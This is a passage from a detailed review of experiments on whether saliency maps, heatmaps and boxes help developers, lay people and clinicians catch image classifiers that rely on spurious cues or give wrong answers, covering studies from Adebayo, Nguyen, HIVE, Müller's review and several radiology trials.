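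They then measured how visually similar the saliency maps were. By their rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty models' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marks only the tag. So a developer who already suspects the tag can confirm the suspicion by looking at the saliency map for a tagged X-ray.

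But the maps of normal models, which did not use the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 in similarity to the same ideal map. Maps can therefore highlight a conspicuous feature whether or not the model uses it, which may also be why workers thought the cab network was using the captions. A highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it unless the developer also knows what a sound model's map looks like.

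If the images don't contain the cue, the developer has even less to go on, because a faulty model's map of an untagged hand X-ray would have to look wrong in some other way. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with those of normal models and concluded that the difference would not alert anyone. Their figures only partly support this, since for three of the four map methods the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule. But a developer normally has just one model and no normal model to compare it with.

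*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score explanation methods on how well they reveal spurious cues that nobody has identified in advance, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some methods may be effective. But the score measures the information in the explanations, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment with Grad-CAM maps suggests that people may not be able to use that information.

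The 2022 study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, again from 1 to 5. Adebayo and colleagues told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw only the model's answers, while others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or the training pictures that had most influenced the model. The table gives the median ratings.

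| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants with answers alone recommended the faulty model, which confirms that the answers didn't reveal its fault. With maps, its rating fell by one point, to the middle of the scale, so the maps made people hesitate but didn't lead them to reject the model. Knowing about the cues made no difference to the median ratings of people with maps. Only participants who had TCAV scores and knew about the cues rated the faulty model below the midpoint. This fits how TCAV works, since it directly scores a property that somebody has already named. A difference of one point may be partly noise, though, because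 medians on a five-point scale are coarse and the participants with answers alone who knew about the cues rated the faulty model above the sound one.

The first practical difficulty is finding an image that contains the cue. Suppose 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry a tag, and a developer inspects maps for 20 X-rays chosen at random. The chance of seeing at least one tagged X-ray is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%.

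A developer who suspects the tag can test it more directly than with a map by adding it to other pictures and seeing whether the answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to calculate their score. Maps would be most useful for suggesting a cue that nobody had thought of. The wolf experiment shows that they can do this when the cue is conspicuous, lies outside the object and appears in the pictures shown.

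### Cues that have no place of their own

The blurred background was much harder to detect than the tag. Even when a model relied on the blur and the picture was blurred, the maps had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 to the ideal map. A map that marked the background perfectly would have shown viewers that the background mattered, but not that its sharpness did.

Many real spurious cues occupy the same part of the image as the legitimate evidence. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network that was supposed to detect hip fractures but based its decisions on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect the whole X-ray, so a heatmap over the hip would look right to a doctor. Skin tone and texture are properties of the object itself, so a highlight on the object will include them along with the features that legitimately support the answer. Alqaraawi and colleagues raised the same problem with lighting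 and contrast.

Automatic searches for cues have the same difficulty. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts pictures into segments and tests each one as a possible cue. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

### Clinicians using a biased model

Unlike developers who set out to find a model's faults, clinicians are busy diagnosing a patient. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. According to The Hospitalist, the study recruited hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023, and randomly assigned 226 of them to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

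Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without a model's prediction, to measure baseline accuracy. Others came with a prediction from a standard model or a biased one. The biased models relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the image explanations highlighted that information.

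Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell 11.3 points below baseline when they saw biased predictions, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. Because the study randomized who saw explanations, it is a fairer test of highlights than the wolf experiment, although the clinicians judged written cases rather than treating patients.

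It is less certain why the highlights didn't help. A highlight can show that the model responded to an area of bone without showing that it treated low bone density as a sign of illness. The ribs also lie across the lungs in a chest X-ray, so a highlight on them may not look out of place. The task matters too, because Jabbour and colleagues asked clinicians to make a diagnosis, not to judge the model, and each clinician saw only a handful of its predictions, which gave them little chance to recognise a systematic fault. Results vary more in experiments that ask medical readers to judge the images themselves.

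### How developers use maps

Developers can do things that participants in most of these experiments couldn't, such as choosing more pictures and testing a hunch. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) ran a formative study and repeated rounds of joint design to learn how practitioners use explanations to find faults in image models. The practitioners combined visual and textual explanations, searched the data and explored it in no standard order. Balayn and colleagues concluded that developers need interactive interfaces that offer several kinds of explanation and guide the search.

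That is a more promising use of maps than a single look at a few fixed pictures, but it is also open to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. A developer who suspects the hospital tag will naturally look at tagged X-rays, and the normal models in the 2022 study show that the tag may be highlighted even if the model ignores it. Müller cites both Balayn and colleagues and the caption experiment as evidence that maps can mislead people about which features matter to a model. A developer can guard against this by checking the same pictures with a model known to be sound, or by removing the tag and seeing whether the answer changes.

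Software can also choose the pictures, which reduces the influence of the developer's hunches. *Shared Interest* (2022) compares each saliency map with an area that people have marked as relevant. One of its measures is the share of the highlighted area that falls inside the marked area, which would be zero for a husky picture where the map highlights only snow. Sorting thousands of pictures by this share, lowest first, brings such cases to the top even if nobody has thought of snow. However, people have to mark the relevant areas first, and the sorting works only for cues outside them. A fracture detector that responds to the scanner could still score high on every picture, because its heatmap may lie on the hip.

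## How highlights raise agreement with wrong answers

Most people who see a highlight are deciding whether to accept one answer about one picture, not auditing the model. The highlight may help them catch a wrong answer, but it may also make that answer look better supported than it is.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether highlights help people detect wrong labels, using 320 lay people recruited online. Each person saw a picture, the label a standard network had given it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Before each question they read a short definition of the label and saw three sample pictures of it, so they could judge even unfamiliar labels such as "lorikeet".

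Half of the people judged photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 mostly everyday classes. The other half judged photographs of dogs, which the network had sorted into 120 breeds. Nguyen and colleagues removed photographs of dogs that the network had labeled as something other than a dog, because people would have rejected those labels at a glance.

For each collection there were five groups of 30 to 35 people. One group saw only the label and the confidence score, and the others saw something extra:

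- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small share of pixels that most raises the network's score for its answer
- a heatmap of the most conspicuous object, which a separate program produced without using the network at all
- the three training pictures of the predicted class that were most similar to the new picture by the network's own measure, known as its nearest neighbours

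A third of the pictures had correct labels, a third had natural errors, and a third were adversarial, meaning that Nguyen and colleagues had altered their pixels very slightly to make the network fail. The table covers the natural pictures, half of which had wrong labels. The $d'$ values are calculated from the published averages.

| What people saw besides the confidence score | Objects: right answers accepted | Objects: detection rate | Objects: $d'$ | Dogs: right answers accepted | Dogs: detection rate | Dogs: $d'$ |
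|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 61% | 1.34 | 75% | 42% | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM map | 89% | 59% | 1.47 | 78% | 39% | 0.50 |
| Extremal perturbation map | 87% | 60% | 1.37 | 79% | 32% | 0.35 |
| Heatmap of the main object | 84% | 60% | 1.25 | 71% | 46% | 0.46 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89% | 63% | 1.58 | 80% | 33% | 0.39 |

On everyday objects, no heatmap changed the detection rate by more than two points. On dogs, people with extremal perturbation maps accepted 68% of the wrong breeds, compared with 58% for people who saw only the confidence score. The Grad-CAM group accepted wrong breeds two points more often than the confidence-only group, but each group judged only about 300 such pictures, so this difference could easily be chance. Across natural and adversarial dog pictures combined, the extremal perturbation and nearest-neighbour groups were significantly less accurate than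 the group without explanations, but the Grad-CAM group was not.

People often accepted wrong answers based on the confidence score alone. When the network gave a wrong breed with at least 80% confidence, people without explanations caught only 26% of the errors. Grad-CAM highlights lowered this to 20%, and extremal perturbation highlights lowered it to 15%.

These figures come from a set of pictures in which wrong answers were far more common than usual. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for the mix of right and wrong answers in the full collections. On everyday objects, people with only the confidence score would be right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%. An automatic rule that accepts any label above a confidence threshold scores 80.8%. The gain from heatmaps comes mostly from people accepting more right answers. They accepted 92% of the network's confident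 right answers without a map and 98% with Grad-CAM. They accepted 96% even with the heatmap that had no connection to the network, so much of the benefit may have nothing to do with explaining the model.

The two ways of scoring gave very different results for nearest neighbours. On dogs, people who saw nearest neighbours caught only a third of the natural errors. Yet in the realistic mix they had the highest estimated accuracy of any group, 82.9%, because they accepted nearly all of the network's confident right answers. That high accuracy is misleading if the explanation is meant to help people overrule the model.

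Results on adversarial pictures differed in a similar way between objects and dogs. On everyday objects, people shown heatmaps did at least as well as those shown only the confidence score, and people shown nearest neighbours did best, with a detection rate of 75.1%. On dogs, the group shown only the confidence score caught the most errors. Since a third of the pictures were adversarial, the published averages imply detection rates of about 68% for that group, 65% with Grad-CAM and 59% with extremal perturbation.

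Nguyen and colleagues repeated the everyday test with 11 machine learning researchers. Those who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68% of the time, and those who saw nearest neighbours were right 77% of the time. The groups were tiny and every group saw explanations, but the results don't suggest that understanding how a map works protects people from its influence.

### When the official label is the problem

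Some answers that ImageNet counts as errors are defensible. Nguyen and colleagues looked at everyday pictures where the network was moderately confident and people shown nearest neighbours misjudged its answer. About 63% of these pictures had debatable official labels. One shows a spider in its web, and accepting "spider" counted as a mistake because the official label is "spider web". Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, used human judges to argue that ImageNet scores vastly underestimate such networks' accuracy.

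The detection rates for everyday objects are therefore probably too low in every group. This doesn't affect comparisons between groups much, since all of them judged pictures from the same pool. The same explanation applies less to adversarial pictures, where someone deliberately caused the error. Stock and Cisse tested maps on these too, and Müller summarises the result as an increase in agreement with the network's wrong answers.

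### Judging an explanation without the answer

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing visual explanations with people, left out the class names so that participants had to judge by the explanation. In its agreement task, they saw a picture and the explanation for one prediction, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right.

Kim and colleagues tested four methods on pictures of 200 bird species, and two of them on ImageNet as well. Besides Grad-CAM, they used BagNet, a network that scores small patches of the picture separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the calculation itself. ProtoPNet matches regions of the picture with small patches from training pictures, called prototypes, and shows the pairs. ProtoTree follows a decision tree to an answer, checking for a prototype at each step. Each of the 19 experiments had 50 online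 workers, for a total of 950. The table shows how often they believed the predictions, with $d'$ again calculated from the averages.

| Method | Pictures | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72% | 67% | 0.15 |
| BagNet | Birds | 76% | 58% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73% | 54% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66% | 63% | 0.09 |
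| Grad-CAM | Everyday objects | 71% | 55% | 0.42 |
| BagNet | Everyday objects | 66% | 64% | 0.04 |

In all six HIVE experiments, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. They compared people's answers with random guessing because, they argue, a picture with neither a label nor an explanation gives people nothing to judge. That is reasonable, but without a group that saw no explanation, HIVE can't show that explanations *raised* belief in wrong predictions. People who have no idea may simply tend to answer "probably right". The experiments do show that the explanations barely helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

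A general tendency to say yes can't affect results on the other main task. People saw four candidate predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct, so chance was 25%. With Grad-CAM on birds, people picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues also asked which of the four the model had chosen. On the pictures that the model got wrong, people identified its choice 53.6% of the time. So the maps gave people some usable information about which answer the model favoured, but didn't help them find the right one when the model was wrong.

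Participants still liked having explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE's fine-grained ratings are unreliable because people disagree about what each step on the scale means. They also object that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one matched the picture, although the models use all of these match strengths to reach an answer. They point out that there was no reason to think the participants knew the differences between 200 kinds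 of bird.

The objection about hidden values is valid for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, whose figures show simplified versions of the explanations. But Kim and colleagues simplified them because pilot participants found the originals overwhelming, so showing everything might not have helped. The objection doesn't apply to Grad-CAM or BagNet, which don't use prototypes. The objection about ratings matters less than it seems, because the percentages in the table depend only on whether people leaned towards "right" or "wrong", and the choice among four predictions involves no rating scale. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose birds so that people would have to rely on the explanation. Many real users are in that position, but the results may not apply to birdwatchers. The lack of a group that saw no explanations is a larger weakness than any of these if the question is whether highlights cause over-reliance.

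### Agreement with uncertain answers

Highlights could also shift people's agreement towards the answers they should doubt most. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023) had people classify images and texts with advice from an AI system whose confidence varied, and showed each participant one of three styles of explanation. According to Müller, the image task used handwritten digits, and saliency maps did not make people more accurate. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw the maps agreed more with the system's unconfident predictions and less with its confident ones.

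Agreeing more with a model's unconfident answers is worse than agreeing more with all its answers, because the unconfident ones are usually wrong more often. A confidence score would normally warn people about them. But it isn't clear how general the effect is. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, which showed participants the score, extremal perturbation maps raised acceptance of wrong breeds about equally at low and high confidence. Participants in Cau and colleagues' experiment relied mainly on the image or text itself, which limits how much harm a map can do when the object is as familiar as a digit.

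### Why a highlight persuades

People may treat any highlight as proof that the model has a reason, but this doesn't fully explain the higher agreement, because a heatmap of the main object lowered agreement on dogs. People shown that heatmap accepted 63% of all labels on natural pictures, compared with 67% for people with no explanation and 73% for people with extremal perturbation maps. Nguyen and colleagues found that the network's own maps often covered the dog's face, which looks like a sensible place to identify a breed. The heatmap of the main object covered the whole body or sometimes something irrelevant, and people distrusted it.

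People may take a plausible highlight as evidence that an answer is right. Müller cites an experiment in which well-placed highlights increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. But Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM map covered the object and how confident people were in the prediction. Müller also reports that distorting the maps made no difference when people estimated ages from faces. Plausibility probably matters, but it evidently depends on more than whether the highlight covers the right object.

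Another possible cause is that maps for right and wrong answers look alike. HIVE has the best evidence for this. In one version of the four-way choice, Kim and colleagues told participants the true class of each ImageNet picture, so they only had to find the map that belonged to it. Their accuracy with Grad-CAM didn't improve, going from 51.2% to 49.2% when the model was right and from 30.0% to 27.2% when it was wrong. Since participants already knew what the picture showed, they struggled because the maps looked too similar, not because they lacked knowledge about the object.

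The nearest neighbours also fit this account, because they helped people when the evidence for a wrong answer looked wrong and misled them when it looked right. When the network labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet, the neighbours were brightly coloured lorikeets that plainly differed from the bird in the picture. Such contrasts are common with everyday objects, where nearest neighbours gave the highest detection rate. When the network labelled a collie a Shetland sheepdog, the neighbours were dogs that a lay person could hardly distinguish from a collie. On dogs, the detection rate fell to 33%.

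The last possible explanation is that people who don't know a class have nothing to check the highlight against. The same network and methods raised acceptance of wrong answers on dogs but not on everyday objects, which seems to fit this explanation. But dog breeds are both less familiar than everyday objects and more alike, so either difference could explain the result. Nguyen and colleagues asked people before each question whether they knew the class. People with Grad-CAM maps were almost equally accurate on the dog breeds they said they knew (60.8%) and on the others (60.3%). This is a weak test, however, because someone can recognise a breed's name without being able to tell the breed from its nearest relative. A study with experienced dog breeders would be a better test.

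This evidence best supports the explanation that the maps look similar for right and wrong answers. That explains why people can't tell the two apart, but not why they err on the side of accepting answers. Their expectation that the model will be right, which people also showed in the belief-projection experiments, may be enough to explain that. A map that looks the same either way gives them no reason to doubt the answer, and one that marks a dog's face may strengthen their expectation.

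### The pattern across 68 studies

Müller's review covers 68 studies from 52 publications. Of the 47 studies that had a no-explanation baseline, 55.3% found that maps improved performance in some respect, 29.8% that they made it worse and 70.2% that they made no difference (roughly 26, 14 and 33 studies). The counts add up to more than 47 because one study can report different effects in different conditions. Müller warns against reading too much into the percentages, since they reflect only whether an effect occurred, not how large or consistent it was.

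Plain maps also did worse than extended versions or other kinds of explanation in about three quarters of 25 studies that compared them. Researchers often run such comparisons to promote a new method, so that figure probably overstates the advantage of the alternatives.

The review found that maps mostly help with the model's wrong answers in AI-focused tasks, but only with its right answers in image-focused tasks. Müller's explanation is that people who judge the image use the map to learn where to look, which helps only if the model has found the right features.

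People could produce the image-focused half of this pattern just by becoming more willing to accept the model's answers, even if they learned nothing. People who agree with the model more often will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, as people shown extremal perturbation maps did on dogs.

The boundary between the two kinds of task is also unclear. Müller concedes this and gives an example of two structurally identical tasks that ended up in different categories. The review classes the dog experiment by Nguyen and colleagues as image-focused and HIVE's agreement task as AI-focused, although participants in both had to judge whether a prediction was right. If the dog experiment were classed as AI-focused, that group would include a clear case of maps hiding errors. The evidence for the image-focused half is also thin, consisting mainly of one experiment with medical experts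 and several in which maps taught people to distinguish similar classes. The abstract of the review's journal version mentions only that the model's accuracy strongly affected the outcomes.

The underlying studies vary a lot in quality. Müller set no minimum standard, and only 52.9% of the studies reported statistical tests of how people performed. Many of the null results may come from samples too small to detect a modest effect. The table of studies lists a benefit for each of HIVE's four agreement and choice experiments, although they compared results only with guessing. Müller also left out experiments with simulated highlights, which researchers draw by hand or otherwise control, while acknowledging that some of these have better methods.

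Two earlier and broader reviews, which Müller summarises, concluded that explanations generally don't help people make better decisions than the model's advice alone, but each included only two or three studies of image classification. Müller's search dates from February 2024, and the newer review by Raees and Papangelis doesn't update Müller's count because it wasn't limited to studies of highlights. Müller included only studies of maps computed from a network, which excludes the boxes that vision-language models write out as evidence. At least 62% of the 68 studies tested lay people and about 9% tested experts in the subject of the images, so the overall figures are a poor guide to how a radiologist would respond.

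## Heatmaps and boxes for medical readers when the AI is wrong

Radiologists and other clinicians who read images can judge whether the marked area supports the model's answer, which most lay people in the dog-breed experiment could not do. A highlight ought therefore to work better for them as a check. But a small tumour on a chest X-ray is harder to find than a barn in a photograph, so clinicians have to search the image before they can judge, and the highlight influences where they look.

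### Following a mark and missing what has none

Highlights can harm medical image reading in two ways. A clinician may follow a false mark, for example by sending a healthy patient for a scan because a box surrounds a harmless shadow. They may also miss an unmarked abnormality, either because they stop searching after dealing with the box or because they assume an image without a box is normal.

Evidence that readers miss disease when software misses it goes back to computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious areas for radiologists. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2004 mammogram experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used it reported cancer, compared with 46% of readers who worked without it.

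Attention can narrow even without software. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule, and about 83% missed it. The article suggests that AI could help by highlighting every anomaly in an image. But the AI could highlight only the anomalies it detects, and a box around one might draw attention away from the rest of the image.

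An unmarked image seems safer to skim when the disease is rare. Bernstein and colleagues cite a review in which AI systems caught 87% of abnormal chest X-rays and correctly classified 89% of normal ones. Suppose a system with these rates draws a box on every image it classifies as abnormal, and 2% of patients have the disease. About 14% of patients with a box and 0.3% of those without one will be ill. A radiologist who skims the unmarked images will be right more than 99 times in 100 and may never learn of the missed cases. If half the patients are ill, as in many experiments, about 13% of the unmarked images show disease, so readers have more reason to search them. Such experiments may understate how often readers miss unmarked disease in routine work.

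### Heatmaps on healthy eyes

The clearest evidence of over-diagnosis with heatmaps comes from a study of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade the severity of 1,796 retinal photographs on a five-step scale. The ophthalmologists graded without help, with the model's grades, or with the model's grades and a heatmap. Integrated Gradients made the heatmaps by fading each picture in from a blank one and adding up how strongly each pixel affected the model's score along the way.

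With grades and heatmaps, the ophthalmologists became more accurate on patients who had retinopathy (P < 0.001) and less accurate on patients who did not (P = 0.006). "No retinopathy" is the lowest grade, so any wrong grade for a patient without it is too high. The heatmaps were therefore associated with more over-diagnosis.

Sayres and colleagues also report how well readers separated eyes with moderate or worse disease from all others. The $d'$ and criterion $c$ in the table are calculated from their averages and describe how readers made that distinction, not how they told right answers from wrong ones.

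| | No help | Grades | Grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse disease caught | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Other eyes wrongly flagged | 3.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| $d'$ | 2.65 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The model's grades made readers better at telling the two groups apart. Adding the heatmap did not change $d'$, but it made readers slightly more willing to report disease. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, readers with the heatmap would catch about one more of them and wrongly flag about five more of the others. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the averages, so the counts only illustrate the pattern.

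The heatmaps may have been more useful on difficult images. In an earlier analysis from the project, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), nine ophthalmologists chose the exact grade for diseased eyes 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with the model's grades and 61.5% with heatmaps as well. The model alone scored 57.5%. The extra benefit from heatmaps came when the image was poor, when the model was uncertain about a diseased eye, and when advanced disease had signs that readers often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. It makes sense to highlight a sign that is easy to overlook, but on a healthy eye a marked area may encourage the reader to find a sign that isn't there.

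One response is to show highlights only on images that the model classifies as diseased. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a system that does this and cites Sayres and colleagues, mainly for their finding that heatmaps lengthened reading times. This rule removes marks from healthy eyes that the model classifies correctly but leaves them on healthy eyes that it misclassifies. It also means that an image without marks is one the model has classified as normal.

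### Boxes on chest X-rays

Bernstein and colleagues tested boxes under the same rule, using made-up AI results so that they could choose which ones would be wrong. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. For each X-ray, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

In the first session, the radiologists had no AI results. In the other three, each X-ray came with the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", which the radiologists believed came from a real program. The label was wrong on 12 X-rays, with "Abnormal" for eight healthy patients and "Normal" for four patients with cancer. In two of these sessions, the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and in the other that it would not. The last session added a box around the suspicious area whenever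 the label was "Abnormal". Bernstein and colleagues excluded one radiologist who had seen through the cover story. The table gives the results for the 12 wrong labels.

| Session | Cancers missed when the label was "Normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the label was "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI results | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
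| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results caused many errors in every session. Without AI, the radiologists missed almost none of the four cancers, but when the AI wrongly labeled them "Normal", they missed between a fifth and a third. Even with the box, they sent about four in five healthy patients with a false "Abnormal" result for a scan.

Apart from their order, the two sessions in which the file kept the result differed only in whether readers saw boxes. Readers missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes (p = 0.04). They also sent slightly fewer healthy patients for scans, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.19). So the boxes around healthy tissue did not make wrong results more persuasive, whereas the extremal perturbation maps seem to have done so with dog breeds. This may be because radiologists know what a tumour looks like.

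The drop in missed cancers is harder to explain. The four cancers the AI missed were labelled "Normal", so they had no box in any session, and the radiologists saw the same image and label whether or not the session used boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving readers more energy to search the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes was always last. By then the radiologists were seeing each X-ray for the fourth time and had already worked with two supposed AI programs that made the same errors, so practice or growing scepticism could also have caused the drop.

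The samples are also very small. Five radiologists reading four X-rays make 20 decisions per session, so the gap between 33.0% and 20.7% is only two or three decisions. On the eight healthy patients, the box changed about two decisions out of 40. The experiment gives strong evidence that wrong AI results mislead radiologists, but only weak evidence that boxes protect them.

In some medical work, the mark is the model's answer, and the clinician corrects it. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians*, studied AI-drawn outlines for bladder cancer radiotherapy. Physicians checked and corrected the outlines, but the accuracy of the corrected versions still depended strongly on the accuracy of the originals. For complex targets, errors in the original outline can therefore carry over into the treatment plan.

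### The right place with the wrong score

In mammography, the AI and the radiologist often mark the same suspicious area but rate it differently. Radiologists rate suspicion on the BI-RADS scale, where 2 means a harmless finding and 5 a probable cancer. If an AI system rates a lump 3 when it should be 4, highlighting the lump can't reveal the error, because the location is correct.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, tested 92 radiologists on 15 mammogram examinations. They scored each breast separately, and eight of the 30 AI-suggested scores were wrong by one or two points. One group could see only the suggestions. A second group could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both a heatmap and a bar chart of features such as the shape and density of the lesion. Four more groups had the same tools as the third group,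 and three of them first watched a video that praised AI, criticised it or did both.

The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the examinations where one was available, usually before they looked at the suggested score. Yet the explanations made no significant difference to their errors. Across all groups, radiologists chose the correct score 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

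Not all of the remaining 72% is due to the advice. The study had no group without suggestions, and the wrong suggestions may have fallen on harder images. But the direction of the errors suggests the advice was a major cause. When the suggested score was too low, 73% of the radiologists' scores were also too low, compared with 16% overall. When the suggested score was too high, 58% were too high, compared with 20% overall.

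A senior radiologist drew the simulated heatmaps over the area most likely to look diseased. That area is probably much the same whether the suggested score is 3 or 4, which would explain why readers consulted the heatmaps often but gained little from them. A heatmap from a real network might have looked stranger and made readers more cautious.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022) used heatmaps from a real network. Four radiologists classified 200 masses as benign or malignant. Other radiologists had already scored every mass as BI-RADS 4, which means suspicious enough for a biopsy, and the biopsies showed that 99 were malignant. The images were cropped to the mass, so the radiologists did not have to find it and the heatmap could only help them judge it.

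After deciding without help, the radiologists saw the heatmap, then the network's prediction and its certainty, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy was 75.0% at first, 75.3% with the heatmap (p = 0.839), and 77.8% once they also had the prediction and certainty, a significant improvement (p = 0.045). The 75.3% may be slightly off, since Jungmann and colleagues also report that readers with heatmaps correctly classified 76.3% of malignant masses and 76.7% of benign ones, which implies an accuracy of about 76.5%. Even at 76.5%, the gain from the heatmap would be small, and the same readers often disagreed with their own decisions from six weeks earlier.

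When the radiologists changed an answer because of the heatmap alone, the change was wrong 55% of the time, compared with 37% for other changes. This comparison rests on few cases, since they changed only about 85 answers in total across both stages. But the result makes sense, because the heatmaps were mostly brightest along the border between the mass and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists were looking for other signs, such as asymmetry. The radiologists found the maps unintuitive at first.

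The heatmaps had more influence when combined with the network's prediction. The radiologists said they would revise their first decision when the network was 70–80% certain and the heatmap looked plausible. Three of the four considered the heatmap useful for checking the quality of the network's work. But plausibility is a poor check when the network highlights the right place and gives the wrong answer, because the heatmap looks plausible then too.

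### Heatmaps shown before the verdict

Readers who see a heatmap without a verdict have to guess what it is evidence for. A bright area over a wrist may mean that the network detected a fracture there, or that it examined the area and found none. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed the heatmap before the verdict to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Radiographers take X-rays, and in the UK some also report on them.

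Each participant judged three examinations of the arm or hand, chosen at random from 21. They first decided from the plain image whether it showed an injury, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and decided again. At the end of the examination, they saw the AI's verdict and its confidence as a percentage, and made a final decision. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The table shows how often participants were right.

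| Group | AI verdict | Before any help | After heatmap | After verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Qualified radiographers | Right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers | Wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the AI's verdict was wrong, seeing the heatmap first lowered accuracy in both groups, and then seeing the verdict lowered it a little more. Most of the drop among students came from the heatmap, before they saw the verdict. When the verdict was right, the heatmap did little for either group and the verdict helped both. The drops on wrong verdicts were not statistically significant, and only 92 decisions followed a wrong verdict.

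The firmest result about the heatmap concerns examinations that showed an injury. Accuracy on these fell from about 66% to 58% after participants saw the heatmap (p = 0.015), then rose to 72% after they saw the verdict. Some participants had evidently seen the injury and then changed their minds because of the heatmap. This is a third way to miss a finding, in which a misplaced or vague mark leads readers to dismiss something they had already found.

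The study's design gives the verdict an advantage over the heatmaps. Participants saw a heatmap for each image but saw the verdict only after viewing all the images of an examination, so part of the gain after the verdict may come from having more information and another look. More than 40% of participants used a mobile phone, on which a faint fracture is easy to miss. Their trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 during the study, but this did not make them better at rejecting wrong verdicts.

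Jungmann and colleagues also showed the heatmap before the prediction and likewise found no clear benefit until the prediction appeared. In the studies by Sayres and colleagues and by Bernstein and colleagues, readers saw the highlight together with the model's result, and the highlight came with some gains. The order of presentation may therefore matter, but none of the four studies compared both orders, and they differ in many other ways. The type of mark also differs, since a box singles out one area for inspection, whereas the heatmap in the radiography study was a coarse patch of colour.

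### Experience and sample size

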